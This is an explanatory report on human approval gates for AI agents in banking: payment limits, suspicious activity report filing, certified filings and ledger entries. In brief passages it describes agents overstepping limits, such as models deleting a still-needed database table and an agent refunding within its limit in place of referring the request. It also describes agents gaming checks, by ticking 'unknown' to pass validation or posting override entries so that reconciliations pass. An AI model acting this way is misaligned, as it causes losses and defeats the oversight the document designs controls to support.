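If the catch rate falls from 70 to 20 per cent, the break-even payment rises to $10,000. A firm that raises its limit to $10,000 in response stops paying for reviews that cost more than they save, but it does not reduce its losses. A $9,000 payment now goes out unchecked, with an expected loss of $27. A $50,000 payment is still reviewed, but the approver prevents only $30 of the $150 expected loss.

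The firm therefore needs other controls. Software that compares the supplier's bank details with a verified record lowers p, and holding payments for a few hours before sending them lowers u. If the comparison halves the error rate, the weak approver's break-even payment rises again, to $20,000, but this time because the risk is lower. The firm can also try to improve q by giving approvers better evidence, though how much this helps depends on measured catch rates, which a later section covers.

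Lowering the limit can backfire too, because approvers who see more payments may read each one less carefully. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable after a certain number of reviews. Dangerous actions got through more often when this reviewer had to check every action than when they checked only some. Turan assumed the fatigue and did not measure it in people, so a bank cannot use the simulation to work out how many approvals are too many.

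### Estimating the error rate

A firm could ask the agent how confident it is in each payment. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested whether eight language models refer decisions to a person when they should, on tasks that included loan approval. It used the break-even rule with a perfect approver and no recovery, under which a model should refer a decision when its chance of being right is below 1 − c/L. The models' behaviour implied that they overestimated their own accuracy in 66 per cent of the 304 combinations of model and test condition. GPT-5-mini's estimated accuracy was close to its actual accuracy on average, at 80 per cent against 78 per cent, but it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 on judging whether comments were toxic. Newer models may do better, but a firm would have to test them on its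 own payments before relying on their confidence.

The firm's own records are a better source, but a new agent has few. If a firm checks n payments and finds no errors, it can be about 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below 3/n. After 200 payments without an error, this upper bound is 1.5 per cent, which gives a break-even payment of $952. After 600, the bound is 0.5 per cent and the break-even payment is $2,857. The firm can start with a low approval limit, raise it as evidence accumulates, and lower it if the vendor changes the model.

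Records of payment errors should come from a thorough check of the payments, because the approver's rejections don't include the errors she missed. If she rejects one payment in 1,000, always correctly, but catches only 20 per cent of errors, the true error rate is one payment in 200.

### Two attempts to price agents' actions

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, estimate review costs as part of a scheme for insuring AI agents. They sort actions into nine classes: read, validation, write, execute, message, support change, database, financial and delete. They also score how hard an action is to undo, from 0 for reading to 0.9 for a completed financial transaction and 1 for permanent deletion. Under their scheme, a person should step in when doing so would reduce the expected insurance claim by more than the cost of the review. This is close to the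 break-even rule, but it counts only insured losses, so a bank would have to add the losses that fall under its deductible.

Xu and colleagues estimate that review costs $20 for read-only work, $45 for customer support, $80 for coding and $220 for financial operations. They based these rounded figures on assumed review times, US wage data and overheads. Using $220 instead of $6 raises the break-even payment in the example to about $105,000. The higher figure is for a compliance specialist's review and the lower one is for a clerk's four-minute check, so a firm should time its own reviews before adopting either.

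Xu and colleagues tested the scheme on 25,000 simulated episodes and 1,000 real logs of coding agents, 41 of which they assigned to a financial customer profile. On the real logs, choosing cases by expected loss led to intervention in 18.8 per cent of cases and an average loss of $3,069 in the worst 5 per cent. Intervening whenever an agent used a dangerous type of tool led to intervention in 25.7 per cent of cases and an average loss of $5,018 in the worst 5 per cent.

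This gives some support to choosing cases by expected loss, but the dollar losses come from rules that Xu and colleagues wrote, since insurers have no substantial claims history for agents. The same rules choose the cases and value the losses, which probably makes the method look better than it is. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, but that does not confirm the dollar amounts. Xu and colleagues also assume how much loss a review prevents, so their study provides no evidence about q. The score of 0 for reading is hard to defend for a bank, because 93.1 per cent of the 10,037 public cyber incidents they used to check their categories involved exposed private data or secrets.

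*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into seven classes: reading, adding data, changing data, destroying data, small payments, large payments and commitments to outsiders. An action that both moves money and binds an outsider counts as a commitment. The software gives the agent a risk budget and sets aside a reserve for each risky action, based on a cautious estimate of how much worse it could turn out than a safe alternative. Small payments need no reserve. If an action's reserve fits within the remaining budget, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, a large payment becomes a draft for a person to approve, and a commitment goes to a person.

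Chen gives no dollar figure for review, but his refund simulation penalizes refusing legitimate requests, because otherwise the safest-looking policy would be to block everything. A firm should include the cost of such refusals in c.

A budget that limits total loss can, if it is large enough, let a dangerous action through without human review. Chen had three language models work on a live database. A budget of 500 units prevented all the losses in 30 runs, but with 6,500 units, two of the models deleted a table in all five of their runs even though it was still needed. A bank using this method would therefore still need a list of actions that always require human approval.

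The rest of Chen's data come from replayed database proposals, five simulated refund scenarios and 60 public records of retail and airline agents. The budget needed to release half of an agent's authority ranged from 289 units for refunds to 6,457 for databases, so a limit that suits one kind of work may be useless for another. Chen describes the live test as pilot-scale. No human approvers took part, so it cannot show how many bad proposals they would have stopped.

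### Repeated errors and split payments

The break-even rule applies to each payment separately. If an agent misreads a field in its supplier list and sends 1,000 payments of $2,000 to the wrong accounts, every payment is below the $2,857 limit, but the firm permanently loses $1.2 million. If errors were independent, about five of the 1,000 payments would be wrong and the firm would lose about $6,000. A 1-in-200 chance that all 1,000 are wrong has the same average loss, but a small firm might not survive losing $1.2 million.

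Making more payments does not average out this risk. Xu and colleagues show that if a shared fault occurs with probability s and raises the average loss per case by D, the variance of that average approaches s(1 − s)D², rather than zero, as the number of cases grows. In the example, this gives a standard deviation of about $85 per payment, compared with an average loss of $6.

A rate limit is the most direct remedy. If the software stops the agent before its payments exceed $25,000 in an hour, and keeps it stopped until a person restarts it, only 12 of the wrong payments go out and the firm loses $14,400. The person has to examine the payments before restarting the agent, or the limit only slows the loss.

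The firm can also send a random sample of small payments for approval. With a 2 per cent sample, about 20 of the 1,000 wrong payments would reach an approver. An approver who catches only 20 per cent of errors would have about a 1 per cent chance of missing all 20 if her misses were independent. They may not be, since an approver who fails to recognise the wrong account once may keep missing it. Sampling is also slower than a rate limit, because on average about 50 payments go out before one is sampled.

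*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a similar policy for errors that spread from one unreviewed action to the next. In its example, the harm per action starts at a third of the review cost, and the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of actions. If a review costs $6, this policy costs about $4.44 per action, compared with $6 for reviewing everything and $4.56 for reviewing nothing. The saving over no review is only 12 cents per action and depends on an assumed rate of spread.

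Splitting a large payment into small ones also defeats a limit on single payments. In one of Chen's tests, the software blocked a $500 refund but let through ten $50 coupons, because each coupon fell under the cap for small payments. Chen proposes adding up the amounts for each merchant, customer and period. The software must assess the whole group against the budget before it releases the first coupon. If it only updated the running total as coupons went out, by his formula seven of the ten would go out before the budget ran out. Assessing the group in advance is possible only if the software can identify the ten coupons as belonging together.

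An agent can get around an approval limit without intending to. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a support agent with a $500 limit per refund receives a request for $1,200. The right response was to refund nothing and refer the request to a person. In nine cases an agent made a refund within the limit instead. A firm can prevent this by locking the whole request until a manager decides. *SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, notes that rules applied to single transactions do not account for total spending, repetition or timing.

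Cumulative limits prevent an agent from avoiding approval by splitting a large payment into smaller ones. In a worked example from *Provable Compliance* (2026), which proposes a protocol for controlling agents' payments, a purchasing agent may spend up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 a month on approved cloud services. If it split a $50,000 invoice into ten equal payments in one month, the sixth would exceed the monthly limit. *Provable Authority* (2026) continues the example by restricting the agent to approved suppliers and requiring two people to approve a $50,000 payment to a new one. Their approval covers only that payment and leaves the agent's own limits unchanged, so that one exception doesn't make the next easier.

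The total must include payments in progress, or two payments started at the same time could both use the same remaining $5,000. *AESP* (2026), another proposed protocol, counts them towards rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals. Rolling periods stop an agent from spending a full month's allowance on 31 January and another on 1 February. But AESP allows a payment if any of the agent's policies permits it, so a loose emergency policy can override a strict everyday one. AESP therefore requires a person to authorise any change that widens an agent's permissions.

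Limits also block legitimate payments. *APEX* (2026) reports a small experiment with agents that buy online services. Spending limits cut total spending by 27.3 per cent, but only 52.8 per cent of requests succeeded. A bank would do better to send payments above a cumulative limit to an approver than to reject them.

### Harms without a price and acts without a threshold

There is no agreed dollar value for the harm of wrongly freezing a customer's account. The compensation a bank usually pays is a poor substitute, because customers who never complain receive none. The bank can instead use the formula to calculate how large the harm must be to justify the cost of review. With the original error rate, catch rate and review cost, and no recovery, that amount is $1,714. Managers who cannot agree on an exact value may still agree that a wrongful freeze is worse than losing $1,714. If they can't,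 the bank can require approval for every act with a high customer impact rating.

The formula does not apply where the law requires a person's signature or judgement, whatever the review costs. The break-even sum also does not determine accounting materiality, which depends on what would matter to a reasonable investor.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests asking a person if the agent's confidence is low, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds a spending limit. Any one condition is enough, so the agent would have to ask before an irreversible action even if the sum is small. A bank would need a narrower list of irreversible actions than the guide's, which includes sending emails.

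A firm should prohibit some acts even if a person approves them, such as an agent raising its own spending limit, or adding a new supplier and paying it in the same session. It should withhold the permissions these acts require rather than rely on written instructions, which an agent may ignore. In the $1,200 refund test, teams of agents without an enforced limit often referred the request correctly. But *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* points out that nothing in their software would have stopped a worse model or a successful attacker from paying the full amount.

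## Regulatory filings

US law requires certain officers to sign a listed company's annual report. The Treasury's rule on suspicious activity reports (SARs) does not require any particular person to approve them. A bank therefore has much more discretion over who approves its SARs, which it may file by the thousand, than over who approves its annual report.

### The suspicious activity report, step by step

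Under the rule, which the government publishes online as eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, a bank must file when a transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect any of the following:

- The money comes from crime, or the transaction is meant to hide that it does.
- The customer designed the transaction to evade the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering.
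- The transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts.

The bank must file the report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, within 30 calendar days of first detecting the facts. It may take another 30 days to identify a suspect, up to a maximum of 60 in all. If the laundering is still going on, the bank must also telephone law enforcement immediately.

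| Step | What an agent can do | Where a judgement has legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Match transactions against rules and rank the results | Setting the filters, which determines what the bank examines |
| Investigation | Gather account history, customer records and news | Concluding that the activity is suspicious, which starts the 30 days |
| Decision | Recommend filing or closing | Filing or closing the case |
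| Narrative | Draft the account and check its dates and sums | Describing a person's conduct to the authorities |
| Submission | Fill in and send the form | Disclosing the suspicion to the government |
| Retention | Store the report and its evidence for five years | Choosing which records count as supporting documents |

A bank should require human approval before an AI agent changes the filters in its transaction monitoring system, even if the agent handles alerts alone. An agent that adjusts the filters to reduce false alarms could stop thousands of transactions from reaching an analyst. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the manual that US bank examiners share, advises that changes to a monitoring system should generally need approval from the compliance officer or senior management.

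An agent also makes it harder to say when the 30 days begin. According to the FFIEC manual, the period starts when an appropriate review finds the activity suspicious, not when an automated system flags it. Suppose an agent concludes on 3 March that a customer's deposits look like money laundering, and an analyst first opens the file on 28 March. The bank could argue that it detected nothing until the 28th, but an examiner could cite the agent's note as evidence that the bank had reason to suspect laundering on the 3rd. The manual does not address this situation, so counting from the agent's conclusion is safer.

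FinCEN's filing system rejects a form that leaves certain critical fields blank, though the bank can tick "unknown" instead. This check catches an AI agent that omits a customer's date of birth, but not one that enters the date of birth of another customer with the same surname, or ticks "unknown" because that is the quickest way to get the form accepted.

The bank must keep the supporting documents for five years and hand them over on request. The FFIEC defines these as all records that helped the bank decide that the activity required a report. An agent's summary of the evidence fits that definition, and its recommendation probably does too. A bank that deletes its agent's logs after 90 days may therefore be deleting documents it must keep. Keeping the logs may not be enough, because, as Han points out, a bank could rerun its agents' handling of an alert perfectly and still be unable to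 establish why they escalated it.

The confidentiality rule bars the bank and its directors, officers, employees and agents (in the legal sense) from disclosing a SAR or anything that would reveal that one exists. The FFIEC extends this to revealing that no report exists. An AI agent that answers customers' questions should therefore have no access to these files, since even "we have not reported you" would be a breach. Sending the evidence to a model hosted by another company raises a similar problem. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025), a study of a system that drafts SARs, describes software that masks sensitive details before the text goes to an outside model and restores them in the draft.

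### Whether US rules require a person to review every report

The US rule on suspicious activity reports (SARs) requires "every bank" to file them but doesn't require a human to review them first. Suppliers of reporting software often tell banks that US rules do require this review for every SAR. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) likewise describes AI-drafted reports as "still requiring human review before submission", which may well describe what most banks do.

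One bank put this to the test. In February 2019 it asked the OCC whether it could file reports on structuring automatically. Structuring means breaking up cash transactions to avoid the separate report that banks must make on cash above $10,000 in a day. Under the bank's plan, software would detect the pattern in the accounts of US consumers, write the narrative from account data and file the report, with no manual investigation. In the OCC's *Interpretive Letter #1166* (2019), the agency's chief counsel concluded that its rules permitted this, on conditions that the bank had largely proposed itself:

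- An analyst investigates if the customer has been the subject of an earlier SAR, if the alert involves anything besides structuring, or if there are other high-risk activities close in time, such as wires to certain countries.
- After a filing, any new alert on the account within 90 days triggers a manual review of the old and new transactions. So does a request from law enforcement for the underlying data.
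- Staff check a sample of the filed reports and amend any that fall short.

The OCC reasoned that structuring takes little judgement to spot, because the sums and their timing are objective grounds for suspicion. It contrasted this with transactions that are merely out of character, where the rule requires the bank to examine the available facts before it decides.

The letter gives only limited support to a bank that wants an agent to file on its own. It concerned fixed software applied to one simple pattern, and the OCC relied on what the bank had told it. The OCC left FinCEN to decide whether the process met FinCEN's parallel rule and whether the reports would qualify for the safe harbour, which protects a bank from lawsuits by the people it reports.

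FinCEN has since given the letter some support. In FAQs issued jointly with the banking agencies, FinCEN (2025) noted that nothing in its discussion of structuring should conflict with the letter or with a bank's ability to use suitably tailored automated monitoring. It added that banks need not carry out a separate review, "manual or otherwise", of a customer after filing a report. Christina Cornell-Pape, acting head of anti-money-laundering at the FDIC, told bankers at an event that they need not search by hand for structuring that their automated system has not flagged (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). Her remark concerns detection and does not settle whether a person must read a report before the bank files it.

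The suppliers' claim therefore misstates the rule, but it is often good advice. A national bank with controls like those in the letter has a reasonable case for filing structuring reports automatically. The out-of-character cases depend on whether a customer's explanation is believable, and neither the letter nor the FAQs endorses letting a language model examine the facts in place of an analyst. A bank could argue that the rule refers to the bank examining the facts and that an agent's work is the bank's work, but it would be taking a legal risk to save perhaps half an hour of an analyst's time.

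Pending reforms have not changed this. FinCEN proposed new rules for anti-money-laundering programmes in April 2026, but Mondaq's *FinCEN’s Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026) says the proposal does not cover changes to SAR requirements. The accounting firm BDO (2026) still listed the April rules as a proposal in August. FinCEN's proposal of 17 November deals only with identifying the owners of business customers, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). The April proposal could still encourage banks to automate. Gibson Dunn's *FinCEN proposes rule to fundamentally reform financial institution programs* (2026) explains that when weighing enforcement, FinCEN's director would have to consider whether a bank had advanced the agency's priorities, for instance by using AI effectively.

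### Deciding not to file

In the 2019 letter, the OCC allowed a bank's software to file reports without a person, but not to close alerts without one. The difference matters because an investigator may notice that a needless report is thin, while nobody outside the bank sees a wrongly closed alert. The safe harbour also protects only a bank that discloses a suspicion, not one that should have done so and didn't.

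Each time an agent closes an alert, it decides not to file a report. Suppose it closes 1,000 alerts a day, and an analyst reviews a random 300 of them and finds no mistakes. By the 3/n rule for error-free samples, the bank can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of closures are wrong. That still allows for up to ten missed reports a day. To lower that limit to one a day, the analyst would have to check 3,000 closures without finding a mistake.

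Checking every closure would defeat the purpose of the agent, so a bank has to choose which ones to hold for human review. The exceptions in the OCC's letter are a good starting list, even though the letter is about filing reports rather than closing alerts: customers with an earlier SAR, alerts of more than one type, and wires to high-risk countries. Hsu and colleagues describe a securities-trading surveillance agent that closes low-scoring alerts with a written rationale and escalates anything involving a restricted security or an unknown pattern. They place it in the second-highest of their five tiers of autonomy and warn that the risk lies in the handoff to a person. The bank also needs to check closed alerts at random, because the agent won't escalate a pattern it fails to recognise as unknown.

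Guidance on recording decisions not to file has become looser. FinCEN stated in the FAQs that banks have no duty to document these decisions, and that a short statement is usually enough if they choose to. PYMNTS, a payments news site, called this a major shift, although FinCEN had only ever encouraged the practice. The test procedures in the examiners' manual still include checking whether a bank has FFIEC procedures for documenting such decisions, although a notice at the top of the manual refers examiners to the FAQs as the most current guidance. According to Mondaq, the law firm K&L Gates still considers documentation prudent.

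Banks have more reason to keep records of an agent's decisions than of an analyst's. An analyst may remember why she closed a case in May, and writing down her reasons takes time. An agent can produce the record with very little effort, and without it the bank has no evidence of why the case was closed. The FFIEC calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment" and tells examiners not to criticise a bank that followed its process and decided against filing, unless the failure to file is significant or there is evidence of bad faith. A bank can hardly claim that protection for an alert if it cannot show what its agent considered.

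### How well language models draft and sort reports

The evidence is thin, and none of it measures how often a model's false statement reaches the government.

Naik and colleagues first gave raw case data directly to general language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, both since superseded. The models drafted acceptable suspicious activity reports (SARs) for simple cases. In cases with several suspects and long transaction histories, they invented interactions and transactions even when instructed to add nothing, and correcting the drafts used up the time saved. The researchers cite hallucination rates above 20 to 30 per cent from other work, but did not measure the rate on SARs.

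The researchers then built a system of specialised agents, with one to detect the type of crime, another to write the draft and a third to check it. Six experienced investigators at one financial technology company rated the drafts. The reported results of 70 per cent for completeness and 61 per cent for time savings are their average scores, 3.52 and 3.06 out of 5, divided by five. Because the scale starts at 1, the worst possible score would be 20 per cent, and 3.06 is almost exactly the midpoint. The 61 per cent does not measure time saved, because no one timed the investigators with and without the drafts. The study supports the modest conclusion that these six people found the drafts fairly useful but still in need of editing, and the researchers intended investigators to edit them.

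Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) studied the step before drafting in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*. Their system recommends dismissing an alert, monitoring the customer or escalating the case, and it must cite evidence for each main claim. It then changes a fact, such as removing a link to a risky counterparty, to check whether the recommendation and reasons change sensibly. They tested it on public synthetic data because banks cannot share real cases.

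The system scored an F1 of 0.62 on escalation. F1 combines precision P, the share of its escalations that were right, with recall R, the share of the cases needing escalation that it found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Torres and colleagues found that their method did better than the rules and other models they compared it with, but its F1 score of 0.62 is too low for it to close alerts alone. F1 combines precision and recall, so it does not show what share of the cases that need escalation the system would miss. If precision and recall were equal, it would miss 38 per cent. At worst, with perfect precision, recall would be 0.45 and it would miss 55 per cent. It could also find every case but raise many false alarms. A bank that wants an agent to close alerts therefore needs to know the recall separately.

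Their scores were 0.98 for citation validity and 0.88 for how well the evidence supported the claims. The gap suggests that some citations lead to a real document that does not support the sentence. An analyst who approves the work after confirming only that each cited document exists would miss these errors.

A fluent explanation can help an approver review an alert faster, but it may also make an alert about the wrong customer harder to reject than a confusing chart would. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system in use that looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move money. Analysts disliked its charts of risk factors, but reported that they could form a first view of an alert faster after the developers added a short written summary. The paper also cites earlier work in which over 90 per cent of non-experts found such narratives convincing.

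### Filings that a named person must certify

Sections 302 and 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act require certifications with a listed company's annual and quarterly reports. US banks send their supervisors a quarterly Call Report on their balance sheet and income, and companies file tax returns. The penalties below are the statutory amounts, some of which agencies adjust for inflation.

| Filing | Who signs | What the signature asserts | What a false one can cost |
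|---|---|---|---|
| Company report, section 302 | Chief executive and chief financial officer, separately | The officer has reviewed the report, knows of no material falsehood or omission, and has evaluated the controls behind it | Civil action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
| Company report, section 906 | The same officers | The report meets the legal requirements and fairly presents the company's finances | Up to $1 million and 10 years in prison if knowing; $5 million and 20 years if wilful |
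| Call Report | Chief financial officer, with two or three directors attesting | The report follows the instructions and is true and correct to the best of their knowledge and belief | Up to $2,000 a day for an inadvertent error, rising to $1 million a day or 1% of assets if knowing or reckless; prison for intent to deceive |
| Corporate tax return | An authorised officer | The officer has examined the return and believes it true, correct and complete, under penalties of perjury | Up to three years in prison if wilful; 20% of the underpaid tax for negligence |

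The signer may rely on other people's work, and nothing in these provisions rules out relying on software. The section 302 certification assumes delegation, because the officers certify that they have controls to ensure that others bring them material information. If an AI agent prepares part of the report, it falls within those controls, and the officers are vouching for how the company supervises it. The next section covers controls over the figures themselves.

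The person who signs a filing can't delegate reading it. Officers certify that they have reviewed the report, bank directors attest that they have examined the Call Report, and the officer who signs a tax return declares that they have examined it. A director who has read only an AI agent's two-page summary has not examined the Call Report, so her attestation would be untrue even if every figure was correct.

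SEC rules forbid an officer to have someone else sign the certification under a power of attorney, so a company probably couldn't authorise an AI agent to sign it either. The electronically filed version carries the officer's typed name. The officer must also sign a separate document adopting that typed signature, before or at the time of filing, and the company keeps this document for five years. Banks likewise keep the signed page of the Call Report in their own files. An agent with access to the filing system could therefore submit a report that looks complete but that nobody has signed. The approval gate should check for the signed document before it releases the filing.

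Honest reliance on a system protects a signer from some penalties but not others. The criminal penalties under section 906 apply only to an officer who knew the report was wrong. The lowest Call Report penalty is for banks that had procedures reasonably adapted to avoid inadvertent errors, and the bank has to prove the error was inadvertent. Records of how it tested and supervised the agent would help. Tax law offers less protection. In *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), the US Tax Court refused to excuse a taxpayer who blamed his tax software, reasoning that such software is only as good as the information the user enters.

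### What a correction can repair

A firm can amend nearly all of these filings, but an amendment cannot undo what people did after reading the original.

If a suspicious activity report (SAR) names the wrong person, the bank corrects it by filing an amended report. By then, an investigator may already have searched that person's records or shared the report with another agency. The bank may also have acted on the original report. The FFIEC expects banks to have criteria for closing accounts after repeated reports, so a false report can count against the customer.

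A listed company that finds a material error restates its accounts. It must announce the problem within four business days of concluding that investors should no longer rely on the old accounts, and its officers must certify the amended report. The restatement does not undo purchases that investors made at an inflated price. Stock exchange rules also require the company to recover any bonus that executives earned because of the wrong figures, even if the executives did nothing wrong. Officers therefore have a personal interest in catching an agent's error before filing, apart from any penalty.

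Corrections work best for tax returns. If a company amends its return before the tax authority contacts it about an audit, it can usually avoid the 20 per cent penalty, though it still owes the tax and interest. This relief doesn't extend to fraud. In *Badaracco v. Commissioner* (1984), the Supreme Court held that an honest amended return does not restore the usual time limit for assessing tax if the original was fraudulent.

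### When the queue for approval causes a late filing

A firm can also be late because a correct report is waiting for someone to approve it. This is more likely when an agent speeds up the work before approval and nobody adds approvers. Suppose a bank's approvers can handle 20 SARs a working day, and a new investigating agent raises the number reaching them from 18 to 26. The backlog grows by six a day. If each report arrives with 15 working days left, none is late for ten weeks, and managers may conclude that the arrangement works. By then 300 reports are waiting, which is 15 days' work, and every new report will miss its deadline unless something changes.

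The bank should track how many days remain before each report's filing deadline and review the most urgent first. The number of reports is a poor guide to the workload, since the final stages of preparing one take between 25 and 315 minutes, according to a FinCEN estimate cited by Naik and colleagues. Cases where laundering is still under way should go by a separate route to someone who can telephone the authorities that day.

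Raising the alert thresholds until the approvers can keep up is a poor remedy. The FFIEC examiners' manual warns against tailoring the volume of alerts and investigations solely to existing staff. Under-monitoring can also be expensive. TD Bank left most of its transactions out of its monitoring system while holding down compliance costs, and in October 2024 it pleaded guilty and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Under FinCEN's April proposal, consistently failing to carry out internal controls for lack of resources would be a sign of a material failure of the whole programme, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Proposes Fundamental Reform Of AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026). A bank that writes an approval step into its policy and then skips it when busy could therefore be worse off than one that requires approval for fewer reports and always carries it out.

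The firm also has to decide what happens if nobody responds before the hold expires. If the software discards the SAR, the report goes unfiled though nobody decided that, and if the software sends it, the approval step has only delayed the filing. The firm can avoid both outcomes by passing the SAR to a second approver several days before the deadline. When the law requires the filing and the facts are mostly settled, it is usually better to send an accurate but imperfect report on time and amend it later than to miss the deadline.

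That last option does not exist for a certified report, because the company can't file without the signature. It can notify the SEC that it will be late, which gives it another 15 days for an annual report and five for a quarterly one. If it misses that date too, it loses the use of a quick procedure for issuing securities for about a year. The penalty for a late tax return is 5 per cent of the unpaid tax for each month or part of a month, up to 25 per cent. Blaming the preparer rarely helps. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Boyle* (1985) that relying on an agent to file on time is not reasonable cause for lateness, and in *Lee v. United States* (2023) a federal appeals court applied this to an accountant who failed to submit returns electronically. Both cases involved human agents, but a court would have little reason to be more lenient with a company that relied on software.

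### Reports that firms send automatically in bulk

Prior approval makes little sense for reports that involve almost no judgement. A bank has 15 days to report a customer's cash transactions that total more than $10,000 in one business day, whether or not it suspects anything. Software can add up the deposits and file the reports in batches. An approver would see a name and a sum in each report and have no judgement to make. Securities firms in Britain must report their trades to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) by the end of the next working day, in volumes too large for any team to read.

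These reports still go wrong, usually through the same error repeated many times. In 2019 the FCA fined Goldman Sachs International £34.3 million for 220.2 million errors in transaction reports over nearly ten years. The firm had failed to report some trades properly and had reported others unnecessarily. The FCA criticised how it managed system changes, updated its counterparty data and tested whether its reports were complete and accurate. A person approving reports one at a time would probably have noticed few of these errors, because a report with the wrong counterparty code looks like any other and a missing report never reaches the approver.

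An approver is better used to authorise changes to the reporting rules and the data behind them, after the changes have been tested on past transactions. Each day, software can compare the trades in the firm's own books with the reports that the authority accepted, and a person can look into the differences. If an AI agent repairs rejected reports, a person should approve any repair that changes a fact, such as who the customer was, before the report is resubmitted. Otherwise, the agent could clear rejections by entering any value that the authority's system will accept.

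## Ledger postings and payments

Most ledger postings need less protection than regulatory filings, because a firm that catches a mistake in its own ledger early can correct it without telling anyone outside, while a mistake in a filing has to be reported to the authority that received it. The exceptions are wrong entries that are still in the ledger when the firm publishes its accounts, and entries that send money out of the firm.

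### From a proposed entry to the published accounts

A journal entry records an event as equal debits and credits. A debit increases an expense or an asset, or reduces a debt. A credit does the opposite. Suppose that at the end of December a firm has used electricity it hasn't been billed for yet. An AI agent reads the meter, estimates the cost at $4,000 and proposes an accrual, which records the cost in the month the firm used the power.

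| Date | Event | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December | Accrue the estimated cost | Electricity expense $4,000 | Amounts owed $4,000 |
| 1 January | Reverse the accrual | Amounts owed $4,000 | Electricity expense $4,000 |
| 20 January | Record the actual bill | Electricity expense $4,150 | Amounts owed $4,150 |
| 5 February | Pay the supplier | Amounts owed $4,150 | Cash $4,150 |

The ledger shows $4,000 of the cost in December and the remaining $150, which the estimate missed, in January. Accounting software rejects an entry whose debits and credits differ, but it accepts one with $40,000 instead of $4,000 on both sides, or one that records the electricity as rent.

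An accountant can freely change a proposed entry, but once it is posted she normally has to cancel it with an opposite entry. At the end of the month, staff reconcile the ledger by comparing it with other evidence, such as bank statements. They post adjustments and close the period, so that nobody can add entries to it without special permission. The firm then combines the balances into its accounts. A listed company publishes these every quarter, and an outside auditor examines the annual ones.

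If the agent accrues $40,000 by mistake and an accountant notices on 2 January, while the December books are still open, she cancels the entry and posts the right one. If she notices in March, after the results are published, the same correction fixes the ledger, but investors have already used the wrong profit figure. The firm can usually correct a small error in the current period, while a material one leads to a restatement.

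The payment on 5 February is harder to undo. An opposite entry would add $4,150 to the ledger's cash account but not to the bank account, making the ledger wrong. The firm has to get the money back from the recipient. The US automated clearing house, the network that carries payroll and routine bills, lets a sender reverse certain mistakes within five banking days, though the reversal may fail if the recipient has emptied the account. Once the receiving bank has accepted a wire transfer, the sender generally cannot cancel it without that bank's agreement.

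### Which entries need approval most

The table runs from the least need for approval to the greatest.

| Entry or act | Reason for its place | Suitable approval |
|---|---|---|
| Recurring and rule-based entries | The amount follows from a record, and the next reconciliation exposes most mistakes | A person approves the rule and reviews a sample of entries |
| Estimates and judgements | No document proves the amount | A person approves the assumptions, and each entry above a limit |
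| Manual entries late in the close | Few checks remain before publication | A person approves each entry |
| Entries that override a control | The entry disables the check that would have caught it | Someone outside the team approves each entry |
| Changes to supplier bank details | One change redirects all later payments | A person confirms every change with the supplier |
| Release of funds | The money may not come back | A person approves each payment above the firm's limit |

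Monthly depreciation is a typical rule-based entry. If a machine costs $60,000 and lasts five years, the firm records $1,000 a month, and an approver who saw the same entry 60 times would soon stop reading it. Her time is better spent reviewing the schedule that produces the entries. Suppliers do not always separate such entries from those that need individual approval. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists an agent that prepares recurring entries, accruals and adjustments, with a claimed "70% faster zero-touch journal entry processing". A firm that bought it would want to post the depreciation automatically and hold the adjustments for approval.

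An estimate can change profit without any sign of error. If a bank with $500 million of loans raises its expected losses from 1 to 1.2 per cent, its allowance for bad loans rises by $1 million and its profit before tax falls by the same amount. The approver can't check either percentage against an invoice, and checking the multiplication would tell her almost nothing, so she has to ask why the agent chose 1.2 per cent.

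Manual entries late in the close rank higher because there is less chance to catch a mistake. A wrong entry posted on the 5th of the month can be caught during several weeks of ordinary work or in a reconciliation. If the agent posts one an hour before the period closes, after the reconciliations are complete, it may go straight into the accounts.

An override is even more dangerous. If the ledger shows $12,000 more cash than the bank statement, an agent could force them to agree by posting $12,000 to "miscellaneous differences". The reconciliation would then pass, and the missing money, which might have been stolen, would no longer be flagged for investigation. The person who approves such an entry should not have a deadline that depends on it. Reopening a closed period belongs in the same group.

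A change to a supplier's bank details moves no money, and the firm can reverse it until the next payment goes out. But fraudsters often pose as suppliers with a new account. The FBI counted about $2.8 billion of reported losses in 2024 from business email fraud, which includes this trick. Having the right supplier's name on the payment may not prevent the loss. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the commercial law that US states have adopted, a bank may rely on the account number alone if it doesn't know that the name and number on a wire belong to different people. The approver should phone the supplier on a number from the firm's existing records, since the fraudster will have put his own number in the email.

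Changes of bank details deserve stricter treatment than payments in one respect. The firm can use the break-even limit to exempt small payments from approval, but a change of bank details has no amount to compare with that limit, and the invoices that follow it may be for $400 or $400,000.

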